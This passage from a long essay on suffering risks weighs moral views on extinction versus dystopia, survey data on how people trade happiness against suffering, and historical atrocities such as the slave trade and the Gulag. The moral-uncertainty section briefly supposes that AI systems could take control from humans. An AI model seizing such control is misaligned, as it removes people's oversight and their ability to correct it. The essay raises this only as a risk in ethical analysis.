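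Classical utilitarians have a more direct reason to doubt suffering focus, since they think a flourishing future could be enormously valuable. Many pluralists, who think several kinds of things are good in themselves, can say the same about a future rich in worthwhile life projects. Suppose one intervention raises the chance of a future worth 1,000 units of happiness by one percentage point, which adds 10 units in expectation. Another lowers the chance of a future with 1,000 units of suffering from 0.2% to 0.1%, which prevents 1 unit in expectation. A classical utilitarian should choose the first, while someone who gives a unit of suffering more than 10 times the weight of a unit of happiness should choose the second.

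The choice therefore depends on both moral views and what extra effort can achieve. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares creating a future with vast happiness and little suffering to hitting a bullseye, because so much has to go right, and suggests that avoiding the worst outcomes could be easier. It also expects good opportunities to remain because so few people have looked for them. DiGiovanni notes that the problem may be less neglected than it appears, because people working on political polarisation, for instance, could be reducing s-risks unintentionally. These arguments are reasonable, but they are little help in estimating how much suffering a given amount of work would prevent.

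### The Asymmetry and minimal morality

Some people drawn to negative utilitarianism may really be responding to the difference between helping people who already exist and creating new ones. A popular position in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that deals with creating people, is the Asymmetry. It holds that creating someone whose life contains more suffering than happiness is bad, while creating someone whose life contains more happiness than suffering is at best neutral. The Asymmetry doesn't give suffering priority among people who already exist. But most beings in the distant future don't exist yet, so Baumann thinks the Asymmetry together with longtermism could be enough to justify a focus on s-risks.

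*Population ethics without axiology* (Gloor, 2022) draws on the philosopher Johann Frick, who compares having a child to making a promise. People should keep the promises they make, but that doesn't give them a reason to make more. In the same way, a child's happiness matters if the child exists, but that doesn't give anyone a reason to create the child.

The Asymmetry has some awkward consequences. If creating a wonderful life and creating a mediocre one are both neutral, it is hard to explain why creating the wonderful one would be better. And if happy lives can never make up for miserable ones, creating a billion happy people along with a single miserable one would be bad. Defenders could avoid this second consequence by allowing happy lives to offset miserable ones, while still denying that happy lives are a reason to create anyone. But then a large enough happy population could also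 offset an s-risk, and the Asymmetry would no longer guarantee that preventing s-risks comes first.

Gloor denies that any theory of value is objectively correct for everyone. He bases ethics on people's interests and goals, and distinguishes a minimal morality, roughly "don't be a jerk", from the more ambitious moral aims that some people choose to adopt. To apply this to people who don't exist yet, he imagines a court in which they address their potential creators. They can complain if they regret being born, or if their creators destine them for constant misery, even if the creators also give them a strong preference for existing. They can also appeal to creators who want to do more for them. One might ask for the best chance of a happy life and accept some risk of a bad one, while another might ask not to exist at all unless the risk is very low. Gloor thinks reasonable people can disagree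 about which appeals to grant, but that everyone has to take complaints seriously.

An s-risk could produce an astronomical number of complaints, so minimal morality gives people with very different values a shared reason not to cause one. But Gloor allows an exception for creators who acted on a defensible view of what is best for possible people. Someone who settles a galaxy, expecting most of its inhabitants to be happy and a few to be miserable, could try to claim this exception. Minimal morality is also less demanding than suffering focus, because a duty not to create miserable minds doesn't obviously require anyone to spend a career stopping others from creating them.

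### Moral uncertainty

A person who isn't convinced by any of these views might still give each some chance of being right. DiGiovanni argues that this uncertainty favours reducing s-risks, because severe suffering is bad under nearly every moral view, while the views differ on what is good. The Center on Long-Term Risk makes a similar point with the idea of a moral parliament, in which each view gets votes according to how plausible the person finds it. Reducing suffering would receive many votes and therefore a considerable share of the person's resources.

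A project that is good on several moral views may still not be the best one to choose. Suppose someone gives classical utilitarianism a 70% chance of being right and a view that counts only suffering a 30% chance. A project to reduce s-risks is worth 10 units on either view. A project that makes a flourishing future more likely is worth 30 units on the classical view and nothing on the other, so its expected value is 21. The second project is the better choice even though only one of the views supports it. If it is instead worth −40 on the suffering-focused view, because a larger future could contain more suffering, its expected value falls to 9, slightly below that of the s-risk project. Both calculations assume that value can be measured in the same units on both views, which is controversial.

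DiGiovanni also discusses MacAskill's argument that moral uncertainty favours preventing extinction, because humanity must survive to keep reflecting and correct its moral mistakes. DiGiovanni replies that survival might not preserve this opportunity. AI systems could take control from humans, or settlers could spread so far apart that they couldn't act together on any conclusions they reached. The Center on Long-Term Risk sees some merit in MacAskill's side and says that even people who care strongly about suffering should welcome some efforts to keep humanity's options open.

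### How much depends on the worst cases

In the earlier case of a 99% chance of 1 unit of suffering and a 1% chance of 10,000, ending all the suffering in the likely future would reduce expected suffering by about 1 unit. Halving the chance of the terrible future would reduce it by about 50, although the likely future would be no better. People may undervalue this kind of improvement. Baumann notes that reducing suffering from 10 units to zero tends to feel more worthwhile than reducing it from 100 to 90, though both remove the same amount.

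The result depends heavily on the numbers. The table starts with the original example and then changes one feature at a time.

| | Chance of the terrible future | Suffering in that future | Reduction in its chance | Expected suffering saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1% | 10,000 units | One half | About 50 units |
| Much less likely | 0.001% | 10,000 units | One half | About 0.05 units |
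| Much less severe | 1% | 100 units | One half | About 0.5 units |
| Much harder to influence | 1% | 10,000 units | One two-hundredth | About 0.5 units |

In the last three rows, ending ordinary suffering would do more good. But nobody is likely to end all ordinary suffering either, so it is fairer to compare what the same amount of work would achieve on each problem. In the original example, the terrible future accounts for about 100 times as much expected suffering as the ordinary one. To achieve as much, work on the ordinary future would therefore have to remove a share of its suffering about 100 times larger than the share that work on the terrible future removes.

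The example also ignores everything between the two futures. If a moderately bad future with 1,000 units had a 10% chance, taken from the ordinary future's probability, it would contribute another 100 units. It would then matter as much as the terrible future, and it might be easier to prevent. Baumann isn't sure how much future suffering is in the worst cases rather than in average or moderately bad futures, so he supports only a moderate focus on the worst.

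DiGiovanni says the argument also needs a large part of expected suffering to come from a fairly small number of causes that people can influence. He compares this to mental illness. If most mental illnesses have no common cause, treating each one separately may be the best option. He suggests that future people may end ordinary suffering anyway, because human health and life satisfaction have improved and new technology could replace animal farming. If so, working on it now would prevent less suffering than the example assumes. The evidence is weaker for animals than for people, since factory farming grew enormously while human lives were improving.

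Very large numbers can make almost any possibility seem important. If a terrible future contained 10^30 units of suffering, even a one in 10^20 chance of it would add ten billion units to the expected total. Baumann acknowledges that taking expected values seriously can be hard to distinguish from letting tiny probabilities of huge outcomes decide everything. But he thinks it would be hard to argue that s-risks are improbable enough to cancel out their size. He may be right, but the claim needs evidence about how s-risks could happen, which the arithmetic doesn't provide.

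### Exposing people to extreme harm for others' benefit

The calculations above add up harms and benefits across different people, which many moral philosophers think is a mistake. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, draws on the ethics of risk instead. He argues that exposing someone to a risk always needs a justification, and that larger benefits to other people aren't enough. The justification has to be stronger if the possible harm is extreme, if the person at risk hasn't consented, or if someone else would benefit, especially the person making the decision.

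Imposing such a risk is even harder to justify for what Knutsson calls a pure benefit, one that doesn't reduce anything bad. He gives the example of driving less cautiously than usual to get a badly injured person to hospital, which may be right even though it slightly increases the danger to pedestrians. Driving the same way to make somebody's pleasure more intense would be much harder to defend.

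Knutsson finds these problems in plans to settle space and create huge numbers of happy beings. Such plans could expose future beings, who cannot consent, to extreme suffering. A good future and a terrible one would probably contain different individuals, so the victims in the terrible future would never have had a chance at a wonderful life in the good one. Their situation would differ from that of a patient who accepts the risks of an operation for the chance of a cure, because the possible benefit would go to others.

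Knutsson concludes that people who want to prevent extinction or create a flourishing future should generally choose measures that do not increase the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. He doubts that anything has positive value, but his argument doesn't depend on this. Someone who thinks happiness matters as much as suffering can still object to making one person bear an extreme risk for another person's pleasure.

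One objection is that the argument would also condemn ordinary parenthood. People who have children expose their descendants, who cannot consent to it, to some risk of extreme suffering, and a descendant who suffers terribly gains nothing from a cousin's happiness. Knutsson might not be very troubled by this conclusion, since he calls not creating new beings an exceptionally effective way to prevent disasters in individual lives, but many readers would take it as a sign that the argument proves too much.

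A better defence is that the argument allows risk only when it is justified. Children can relieve loneliness and care for their ageing parents, so the benefits of having them aren't always pure benefits. It is less clear that filling a galaxy with new people would relieve anything comparable. But people who want to prevent extinction can use the same defence. Preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone is not a pure benefit, because it prevents billions of deaths. Knutsson would treat involuntary extinction much like any other mass death. His argument is therefore much stronger against projects to create vast new populations than against efforts to keep existing people alive.

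The argument also supports limits on what people may do more than it supports any particular use of their time. Someone who never exposes future beings to extreme risks could comply with those limits without doing anything to reduce s-risks. Knutsson expects the main objection to s-risk work to be that something else is more important, perhaps because a person in desperate need now has a more immediate claim on others' empathy. He doesn't accept this as a reason against a strong focus on s-risks, though he thinks people should also devote significant resources to current suffering.

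## How people rank suffering, extinction and dystopian survival

Arguments about suffering and extinction often appeal to what most people would find acceptable, and psychologists have started to test those claims. They have studied how bad people think extinction would be and how much happiness people think it takes to make up for suffering. Health economists use a separate method to find out which health states people would rather die than endure. Researchers have paid much less attention to whether people would prefer extinction to survival in misery.

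### How bad people think extinction would be

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, used a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. People who choose the second and third think extinction is uniquely bad, since it kills only another fifth of the population but ends humanity's future.

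Some participants saw only the outcomes. Others also read a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it survived, or a description of that future as better than today in every way, with no war, crime or sadness. The table shows the share who judged extinction uniquely bad.

| Sample | Bare outcomes | Reminder of a long future | Description of a very good future |
|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 50% | 77% |
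| American public | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | Not tested | 77% |
| People who put existential risk first | 86% | Not tested | 95% |

The quality of the future clearly matters to people, but no version described a bad one. These data therefore can't confirm that a terrible future would push the figures below 19%, or that some people would then prefer extinction, though both are natural guesses. The good-future version also said that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which may explain part of its effect.

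The percentages also leave out everyone who gave a different ranking, which was 17% of the British group who saw the bare outcomes and 34% of the equivalent Oxford group. Some of them probably misread the question, but they would also include anyone who thinks extinction is better than life in a ruined world, whose views matter most for comparing extinction with dystopia.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) surveyed two American samples of 185 and 251 people and a Chinese sample of 143. Between 66% and 70% said extinction within the next century would be bad, 7% to 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The median American thought there was a 5% chance of it happening, but the median respondent in the first American sample said the chance would have to be 30% for prevention to be society's highest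 priority.

How highly people prioritized preventing extinction depended heavily on how the researchers asked. In the first American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". When the second sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

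Coleman and colleagues also tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first said how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Answering this question first lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but these participants didn't prioritize extinction over other issues any more than the control group did. In another experiment with 568 people, a short lesson on multiplying probabilities by consequences didn't change priorities either.

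Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a similar gap in a poll of 3,008 registered American voters. While 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. "Don't care" is too strong, since voters can care a great deal about an issue they rank third. Still, these results suggest that most people don't set priorities by the kind of calculation that supports focusing on the worst outcomes. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't look closely at how much more people care about those already alive. That preference could explain the results without any mistake in reasoning.

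### How much happiness people want for each unit of suffering

*Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* (Althaus, 2018) proposes a survey to find out how much good people think is needed to outweigh a given amount of bad. One sample question asks how many happy people a utopia would need to be worth creating if it also contained 100 people in extreme suffering. Althaus would compare each person's answer, expressed as a ratio of good to bad, with the ratio they expect in the future. Someone who wants 100 units of good for each unit of bad should tend to favour preventing extinction if they expect 1,000, but should care more about reducing suffering or improving the future in other ways if they expect only 10.

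The essay is a research plan and contains no survey results. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues answered some of its questions in *Population ethical intuitions* (2022). They asked 474 Americans to imagine a world of 1,000 people. In one version, some people always felt as if they were falling in love and the others as if they were being tortured. On average, participants thought 76% would have to be happy, or about three people for each one in torment, for it to be better that the world existed. In another version, everyone spent some time in each state, and the average answer was almost the same.

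Participants may simply have thought that torture is more intense than falling in love. A follow-up with 356 people therefore introduced a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss, where −1 is very mild unhappiness and +1 is very mild happiness. Four groups each considered one combination. If "mild" means 1 and "extreme" means 100, the average answers imply the exchange rates in the last column.

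| Happy people are | Unhappy people are | Share who must be happy | Implied exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% | 2.6 |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% | 1.8 |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% | 0.05 |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% | 160 |

No single exchange rate comes close to fitting these answers. If 82% of people in a world of 1,000 are mildly happy and the other 180 are in agony, the world contains 820 units of happiness and 18,000 units of suffering. A classical utilitarian would call that world dreadful. When the happiness is extreme and the unhappiness mild, a classical utilitarian would be satisfied if just over 1% of people were happy, but participants wanted 62%. They seem to have noticed which feeling was stronger but taken little account of how much stronger, or else they didn't accept the scale's numbers. If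 the scale is taken at face value, three of the four groups gave suffering more weight than happiness, but the group that compared mild happiness with extreme suffering gave suffering far less weight.

A third study, with 278 people, specified that the happy and unhappy experiences were mild and equally intense. The average share of happy people required fell to about 62%, or 1.6 happy people for each unhappy one. But the average describes the typical participant poorly, because the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants said 50% or 51%, as a classical utilitarian would.

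The Unjournal, an organisation that evaluates academic work, commissioned two reviews of this research, which Reinstein summarises. One reviewer, Stijn Bruers, suspects that people appeared to give suffering extra weight partly because of how the question was worded. Suppose someone calls a world positive only if at least 60% of its people are happy, and negative only if at least 60% are unhappy. She treats happiness and suffering alike, but a researcher who asks only when the world becomes positive will conclude that she gives suffering more weight. Also asking when the world becomes negative would test this.

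The results also change when people consider adding someone to a world. In two further studies, with 157 and 369 participants, Caviola and colleagues asked how much better or worse a world that was empty or contained neutral people would be with one extremely happy or extremely unhappy person added. Participants thought the happy person improved the world about as much as the unhappy person worsened it. This conflicts with the Asymmetry, under which adding a happy person is at best neutral. Bruers has only weak confidence in the result because he expects such judgments to depend on which other populations people could choose.

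People are much more cautious when they imagine causing the suffering themselves. Caviola and colleagues describe a pilot study by the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, in which 14 people considered pressing a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of equally intense pleasure. All of them refused, and the least pleasure anyone would accept was 800 minutes. When the pleasure went to many people for a minute each, all but one participant said no number of people would be enough. In a larger pilot by Caviola and colleagues, 172 people said how many happy people a new world would need before they would create it, if it also contained 10 people who suffered. The median answer was 1,000, or 100 for each sufferer.

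Someone can refuse to press such a button and still think the resulting world would be good. This fits Knutsson's argument that benefits to some people don't justify exposing others to extreme harm. An exchange rate from a button question may therefore measure reluctance to cause harm as well as the weight people give to suffering.

### States worse than death

EQ-5D is a standard questionnaire that describes health in terms of mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. To value each combination of answers, health economists often use the time trade-off method. An interviewer asks someone to imagine living for ten years in a certain state, then dying, and to say how many years in full health would be equally good. If she says four years, the state has a value of 0.4, on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0.

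This doesn't work if she would rather die immediately than live in that state for ten years. In one common solution, the interviewer offers a longer life, with ten years in full health followed by ten years in the bad state. If she considers this life equal to four years in full health, she would give up six healthy years to avoid ten bad ones, so the state has a value of (4 − 10)/10, or −0.6.

The lowest possible value in this version is −1, because she can't give up more than the ten good years on offer. Someone who would have given up 40 good years to avoid the same state also scores −1. Unlike the disability weights discussed earlier, this method can show that a state is worse than death for someone, but it still limits how low the most extreme suffering can score.

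A negative value means that the person would choose no further life over that much time in the state. It doesn't show that patients in that state want to die, since most studies ask members of the public to imagine it, and patients may adapt in ways healthy people don't foresee. It also doesn't mean that anyone else may make that choice for them. A person who would choose death over ten years of her own agony need not think humanity should end if some fraction of people are in agony.

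The blog Slate Star Codex's *Survey Results* (2016) reports a more informal survey of 1,090 volunteers on suffering and oblivion. Respondents were told to ignore the effects on other people and choose whatever would make themselves happiest. On one question, 320 of them, or 29%, would accept nothing less than certain salvation, while some would accept even certain damnation. The volunteers found the survey through social media, so they can't represent the public. But the range of answers makes it doubtful that everyone would agree about fates worse than death if they thought about them carefully. Some respondents also said they couldn't understand how someone could be generally unhappy without wishing they had never been born.

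### Choosing between extinction and dystopia

In published studies and polls, including those from 2025 and 2026, no one appears to have asked a representative sample to choose between human extinction and a permanent dystopia or mass suffering. Caviola and colleagues probably came closest when they asked when it would be better for the world of love and torture to exist than not. The average answer implies that such a world would be better not existing if more than about a quarter of its people were in torment. By that standard, Althaus and Gloor's future with one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones would be well worth having. But extinction differs from a world never existing, because it also kills people and destroys what they care about.

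In another study by Caviola and colleagues, 387 people considered civilisations that would last for millions of years and contain only unhappy people. They preferred smaller civilisations to larger ones, but the median ideal population they gave was 100, even though an empty civilisation would contain no suffering. Participants may have seen some value in a civilisation surviving even in misery, or they may have assumed that a civilisation has to have somebody in it.

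The Cold War provides a looser parallel. According to *Better Dead Than Red*, a history page on American civil defence, 82% of Americans in a poll during the 1961 Berlin crisis preferred nuclear war to communism. This result is hard to interpret without the exact wording of the question. Many of them may have expected to survive a nuclear war, and communism is far less bad than the torture of astronomically many minds.

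In March 2025, people in the effective altruism movement debated online whether to focus on reducing the risk of extinction or on improving the futures in which humanity survives. In *Discussion Thread* (2025), one participant argued that most people already want humanity to continue, so effective altruists should concentrate on keeping the future from being full of suffering. Another, Peter Wildeford, doubted that the two aims were separate, because much practical work on global catastrophes addresses many threats at once. Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* invited philosophers to take a survey of about 50 questions, including whether allowing humanity to disappear would be wrong and whether it would matter if everyone agreed to it.

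A direct survey would have to specify how many people suffer in the dystopia, how badly, whether they also have any joy, and whether extinction is painless. Otherwise, two people who give opposite answers may just be imagining different dystopias.

### Whether these intuitions are moral evidence

People are often insensitive to scope, meaning that their judgments barely change when a problem gets much larger. In one experiment, people offered roughly the same amount of money to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. When Caviola and colleagues asked people to compare whole populations, participants preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. With unhappy people, they always preferred the smaller population, and the preference grew stronger as the numbers rose. This suggests that large numbers numb people less to suffering than to happiness. But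 the largest population tested was ten billion, which is tiny compared with those in most s-risk scenarios.

Other answers are harder to defend. In a study with 482 participants, some compared a world of 1,000 people at −100 with one containing the same 1,000 people and another 1,000 at −90, which is still near-maximal suffering. On average, they slightly preferred the larger world, presumably because its people were less unhappy on the whole, though adding the extra people helped nobody. When asked in general terms, participants said that adding unhappy people was bad even if those people were less unhappy than average. Among those who considered unhappy populations, 35% favored adding such people in one answer and opposed it in the other.

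The anonymous reviewer for The Unjournal questions whether people have real intuitions about such choices, since nobody has experience of choosing between populations. In one of the studies, fewer than half of the participants recognised that two populations contained the same total happiness. Althaus expects many people to make up their numbers, but thinks this can still be better than making up the whole decision. That seems right if people use their answers to find contradictions and think again, but it is a weak reason to treat an average of 3 to 1 as the correct exchange rate.

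Some philosophers rely on intuitions about general principles instead. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, starts with two. The first is that a large enough number of deeply miserable lives is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. The second is that no happy population, however large, can make up for a sufficiently large number of bad lives, even slightly bad ones. If both are true, no amount of happiness could outweigh enough deeply miserable lives, because any happy population would fail to make up for some number of slightly bad lives, and the deeply miserable lives are worse than those.

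This argument doesn't require anyone to name an exchange rate, so it avoids much of the trouble with the surveys. But its first principle applies to any number of slightly bad lives, including numbers too large to imagine. Someone who distrusts people's judgments about ten billion lives has at least as much reason to distrust their judgments about this principle.

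## What past atrocities and institutional cruelty show

No society has caused suffering on the scale of an s-risk, so historical records can't be used to estimate how often it happens. The closest evidence comes from institutions that caused a large amount of suffering for their time. The Atlantic slave trade and industrial animal farming did so mainly as a side effect of producing goods. Soviet labour camps and European courts that tortured suspects used suffering more deliberately.

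### Profit from outsiders

Ships carried about 12.5 million enslaved people from Africa, and 10.7 million reached the Americas, according to *A Brief Overview of the Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade* (Eltis, 2007). The first direct voyage probably sailed in 1519 and the last ended in 1867. SlaveVoyages (2008), a database covering some 36,000 of these voyages, mentions a higher estimate of 15.4 million people shipped. None of these figures includes people born into slavery in the Americas.

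European consumers wanted sugar, tobacco and precious metals, but few Europeans would cross the ocean to work on plantations, and disease had killed much of the native population. Eltis points out that enslaving people in Europe would have been much cheaper than sending ships to Africa. Europeans never seriously considered this, because by then they didn't think they could enslave one another. African traders also refused to sell members of their own societies, but they sold people from other African societies, whom they treated as outsiders. New ocean-going ships let European buyers reach Africa. Planters and traders on both sides of the ocean profited, and consumers got goods that Eltis thinks added very little to human welfare.

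Most of this required no wish to hurt anyone. According to SlaveVoyages, Europeans who thought about the slave trade at all saw no moral difference between shipping Africans and shipping textiles or wheat. But crews also used force to keep control of their captives, who staged major rebellions on about one voyage in ten. Eltis argues that the cost of guarding against rebellions kept the trade much smaller than it would have been. Farmed animals can do little to make their exploitation more expensive, and a digital mind might be able to do nothing if its owner controls the computer it runs on.

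The transatlantic slave trade was still profitable when governments suppressed it, and slave prices were higher than ever. By the 1840s Britain, once a leading slave trader, was devoting a tenth of its naval resources to suppressing the trade, but it stopped only when the Brazilian and Cuban authorities acted against it. Slavery itself lasted until 1886 in Cuba and 1888 in Brazil, according to SlaveVoyages.

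Animal farming also benefits one group at the expense of another, but it is still growing. The world has killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat since 1970. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*, which uses United Nations data, puts the latest total at 87.9 billion for 2024. That was 1.85% more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87%. If the number of animals killed kept rising by 1.85% a year, it would double in about 38 years, although Faunalytics finds that annual growth has tended to slow.

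The count leaves out fish because official statistics record them by weight. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) gives a central estimate of 111 billion farmed fish, with a range of 39 to 216 billion. It also estimates that 74% of farmed land animals live on factory farms, but warns that this figure relies partly on assumptions whose origin is unclear.

Consumers get cheap meat and producers make money, partly because breeders have developed chickens that grow larger on less feed. Our World in Data's *Adopting slower-growing breeds of chicken would reduce animal suffering significantly* finds that this drive for efficiency has made each chicken's pain longer and more intense. Research suggests that some reforms, such as moving hens out of battery cages, greatly reduce the time the animals spend in pain. But even if each animal suffers less, total pain can still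 increase if the number of animals keeps rising, and Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, forecasts that animal farming will expand until at least 2033.

### Cruelty as law and as policy

From the middle of the thirteenth century to the middle of the eighteenth, courts in continental Europe tortured suspects as part of ordinary criminal procedure. Langbein (1978), in *Torture and Plea Bargaining*, stresses that the torture was neither a punishment nor misconduct by officials. To convict someone of a serious crime, judges generally needed a confession or two eyewitnesses. If they had strong evidence but not enough to convict, the law let them use torture to get a confession. This let courts convict people without relaxing their strict standard of proof.

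According to *Judicial Torture in Eighteenth-Century Europe*, judicial torture had been declining long before Louis XVI abolished it in France by declarations in 1780 and 1788. The book calls the familiar account, which credits Enlightenment writers such as Voltaire and Beccaria with ending the practice, "nothing more than a fairy tale", a phrase Langbein had already used. *The Painful Question* (2010), a study of torture in Sweden, reports Langbein's view that the decline began in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. He linked it to newer punishments, such as prison and forced service in the galleys, which judges could impose on weaker evidence than a death sentence required. If he is right, courts had found a substitute for torture well before rulers banned it.

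The bans on judicial torture didn't stop governments from using torture outside the courts. *Torture and the Law of Proof* (Langbein, 1977) became relevant again, according to its publisher, because of the methods American and British interrogators used in Iraq and Afghanistan.

The Soviet government began rapidly expanding its labour camps in 1929 to isolate people it considered dangerous and to exploit remote regions where few would go willingly. The camp system, known as the Gulag, held a peak of 2,614,203 prisoners in 1950 and about 18 million over its lifetime, according to the Platform of European Memory and Conscience. Incomplete records list more than 1.6 million deaths from exhausting work, hunger and disease. The true figure is probably higher, because the camps released some prisoners who were too ill to work.

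Estimates also depend on what is counted. Ellman (2002) cites archival figures showing that 5.4 million people left the Gulag camps between 1934 and 1952, so the number held at any one time is a poor guide to how many passed through. *The Gulag Accounts*, in The Wilson Quarterly, reports the historian R. W. Davies's total of nearly 5.5 million people in 1953, which includes those in prisons, labour colonies and settlements for exiles.

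Profit is a weak explanation for the Gulag. The state gained some mines, railways and canals, but prisoners made up only about 3% of the Soviet workforce in 1940, and the camps continued even though officials knew that forced labour was less productive than free labour. Stalin's death in 1953 led to mutinies in some camps, and his successors began to dismantle the system. A change of leader would not have this effect on a regime or machine that had locked in its goals.

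### Indifference compared with intent

Indifference has been responsible for far more victims. The slave ships and the Gulag together took in about 30 million people, and farms kill nearly 3,000 times as many land animals every year. But these counts don't measure suffering, and most of the animals are chickens, which farms usually kill before they are two months old. If the average farmed animal suffers one ten-thousandth as much as the average captive or prisoner did, farming matches the suffering of all 30 million people in about three and a half years. If the fraction is one ten-millionth, that takes about 3,500 years. Nobody knows which fraction is closer, so the comparison depends on the unresolved problem of how to weigh one species' pain against another's.

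The suffering caused by commercial indifference can grow very large because the money from each chicken helps pay for the next one, whereas a government has to find the money for each additional camp. But a meat company that doesn't care about suffering has no reason to refuse a painless substitute that costs less, while someone who wants a victim to suffer would refuse it.

Judges tortured suspects to get confessions, and Gulag officials withheld food to make prisoners work harder. Both intended the suffering, but as a means to something else, and courts tortured less once they had another way to punish suspects. Judicial torture and the Gulag are therefore weak evidence about people who value suffering for its own sake, such as sadistic rulers or believers in endless punishment.

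### From these cases to the future

New technology usually lets people do more for those they care about and also make use of more beings they don't care about. DiGiovanni gives the example of the Industrial Revolution, which greatly accelerated economic growth but also led to factory farming. Space settlement and digital minds could increase the number of potential victims by a much larger factor. If people in power found these beings useful but didn't care about them, the result could be an incidental s-risk.

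The Center on Long-Term Risk draws a similar lesson, that good values alone don't guarantee good outcomes. It considers technology's record on farmed animals negative, which seems right if the animals can suffer, given how much their numbers have grown. It is less certain that this pattern will extend to the future, because the victims would have to remain both useful and outside moral concern. The slave trade ended while captives were still valuable to their buyers, because enough people had come to see it as wrong. If Langbein is right, judicial torture declined while still legal because courts needed it less. Either kind of change could prevent an s-risk if it came early enough.

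### Declining violence and wider moral concern

The psychologist Steven Pinker takes a more hopeful view of history in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*. He argues that violence has declined over the centuries, citing lower murder rates and the abolition of slavery and legal torture. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that moral concern has spread from family and tribe to the nation, to all of humanity and, for some people, to animals. He thinks reasoning helps drive this expansion, because people who have to justify their conduct to others will struggle to explain why only their own group should count. DiGiovanni cites this trend as another reason to think that ordinary suffering may end anyway.

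The end of the slave trade is strong evidence for this view. In 1792 the British politician Charles James Fox asked Parliament how it would react if a Bristol ship went to France, bought aristocrats from their political enemies and sold them as slaves in Jamaica. Eltis thinks that once someone close to power had asked this, the system was bound to end eventually. The trade disappeared within a century, after people had regarded slavery as normal for millennia.

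That was still too late for most of the slave trade's victims. More than eight in ten of the Africans it transported crossed the Atlantic after 1700, when the trade was already nearly two centuries old. If a future society locked in its institutions at a similar stage, later generations might recognise the wrong but be unable to stop it.

Concern can also expand only partway and redirect harm towards those still outside it. Europeans enslaved one another in the Middle Ages, and bought Africans after they had come to see all Europeans as insiders. Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare* summarises surveys from around the world in which most people found common animal farming practices unacceptable, even in places where people eat a lot of meat. Singer may be right about how people's views are changing, but their purchases haven't changed enough to reduce the number of animals killed.

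Pinker's argument is mainly about rates of violence, whereas s-risks concern the total amount of suffering. If the share of people who suffer violence fell by half while the population grew tenfold, there would be five times as many victims. Trends in violence are also hard to judge because the worst disasters are rare. If wars as deadly as the Second World War started at random, on average once a century, there would still be about a 45% chance of going 80 years without one, so the decades since 1945 are only weak evidence that the underlying risk has fallen.

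### How far the evidence reaches

Animal farming is the clearest example of technology multiplying the number of victims, but it counts only if farmed animals can suffer. The case that they can is strong for mammals and birds but less settled for fish. For someone who doubts that fish or chickens can suffer, the main remaining example is the slave trade, which governments suppressed.

The four institutions are also a biased sample, since they come to mind because they were so cruel. A list of anaesthetics, vaccines and famine relief would give the opposite impression. The four cases can show that an institution can keep causing great suffering for centuries, but not how likely a new one is to do so. Estimating that fairly would require choosing a large set of new technologies and institutions without regard to their results, then counting how many increased suffering.

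Future societies may also be too different for the comparison to hold. Planters needed workers because they had no machines to cut cane, and farmers raise chickens because they can't yet make equally cheap meat without them. An advanced civilisation might do all its work with machines that feel nothing, in which case its indifference to suffering would matter much less.

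## Whether minds that suffer would be useful

A civilisation that didn't care about suffering would have a reason to create it in its machines only if suffering made them cheaper or better at their work. Pain is clearly useful to animals. It interrupts what they are doing, teaches them to avoid what hurt them, and makes them protect an injury while it heals. People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare condition, feel no physical pain from birth. As children they often bite their tongues, burn themselves and walk on broken bones, and injuries they don't notice can ruin their joints.

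Knowing that a stove is dangerous doesn't fully protect children born unable to feel pain. But they usually lack the warning signal as well as its unpleasantness, so we can't tell from their injuries whether a painless signal would have been enough. A machine could also check its sensors for damage all the time, which a child can't do.

Much animal pain and fear is also a false alarm. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse compares such defences to a smoke detector, which people make sensitive enough to go off over burnt toast because missing a fire would be much worse. Suppose fleeing uses 1 unit of an animal's energy, and failing to flee from a real predator does as much harm as losing 100 units. If 2% of rustles in the grass come from predators, fleeing from 100 rustles uses 100 units and prevents a loss of 200, although 98 of the alarms are false. A digital worker with painful alarms tuned in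 the same way could feel most of its pain when nothing was wrong.

Brian Tomasik, who has written widely on suffering in simple minds, asks in *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* why evolution produced pain at all instead of only varying degrees of pleasure. One reason may be that making fire painful is simpler than making everything except fire pleasant. Punishment can also teach faster than reward. With only two options, being told "wrong" reveals that the other one is right, while being told "right" might reflect a lucky guess. But a study with four categories found no difference between positive and negative feedback, which suggests that the advantage comes from the information and not from any unpleasantness.

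### Gradients of well-being

The philosopher David Pearce proposes replacing pain with gradients of well-being. A person would feel wonderful when all was well and merely good when injured, and the drop would be enough to make her look after the injury. Tomasik notes that people whose usual mood is high can generally hold down jobs and take part in society just as people with lower moods do, which gives the proposal some support.

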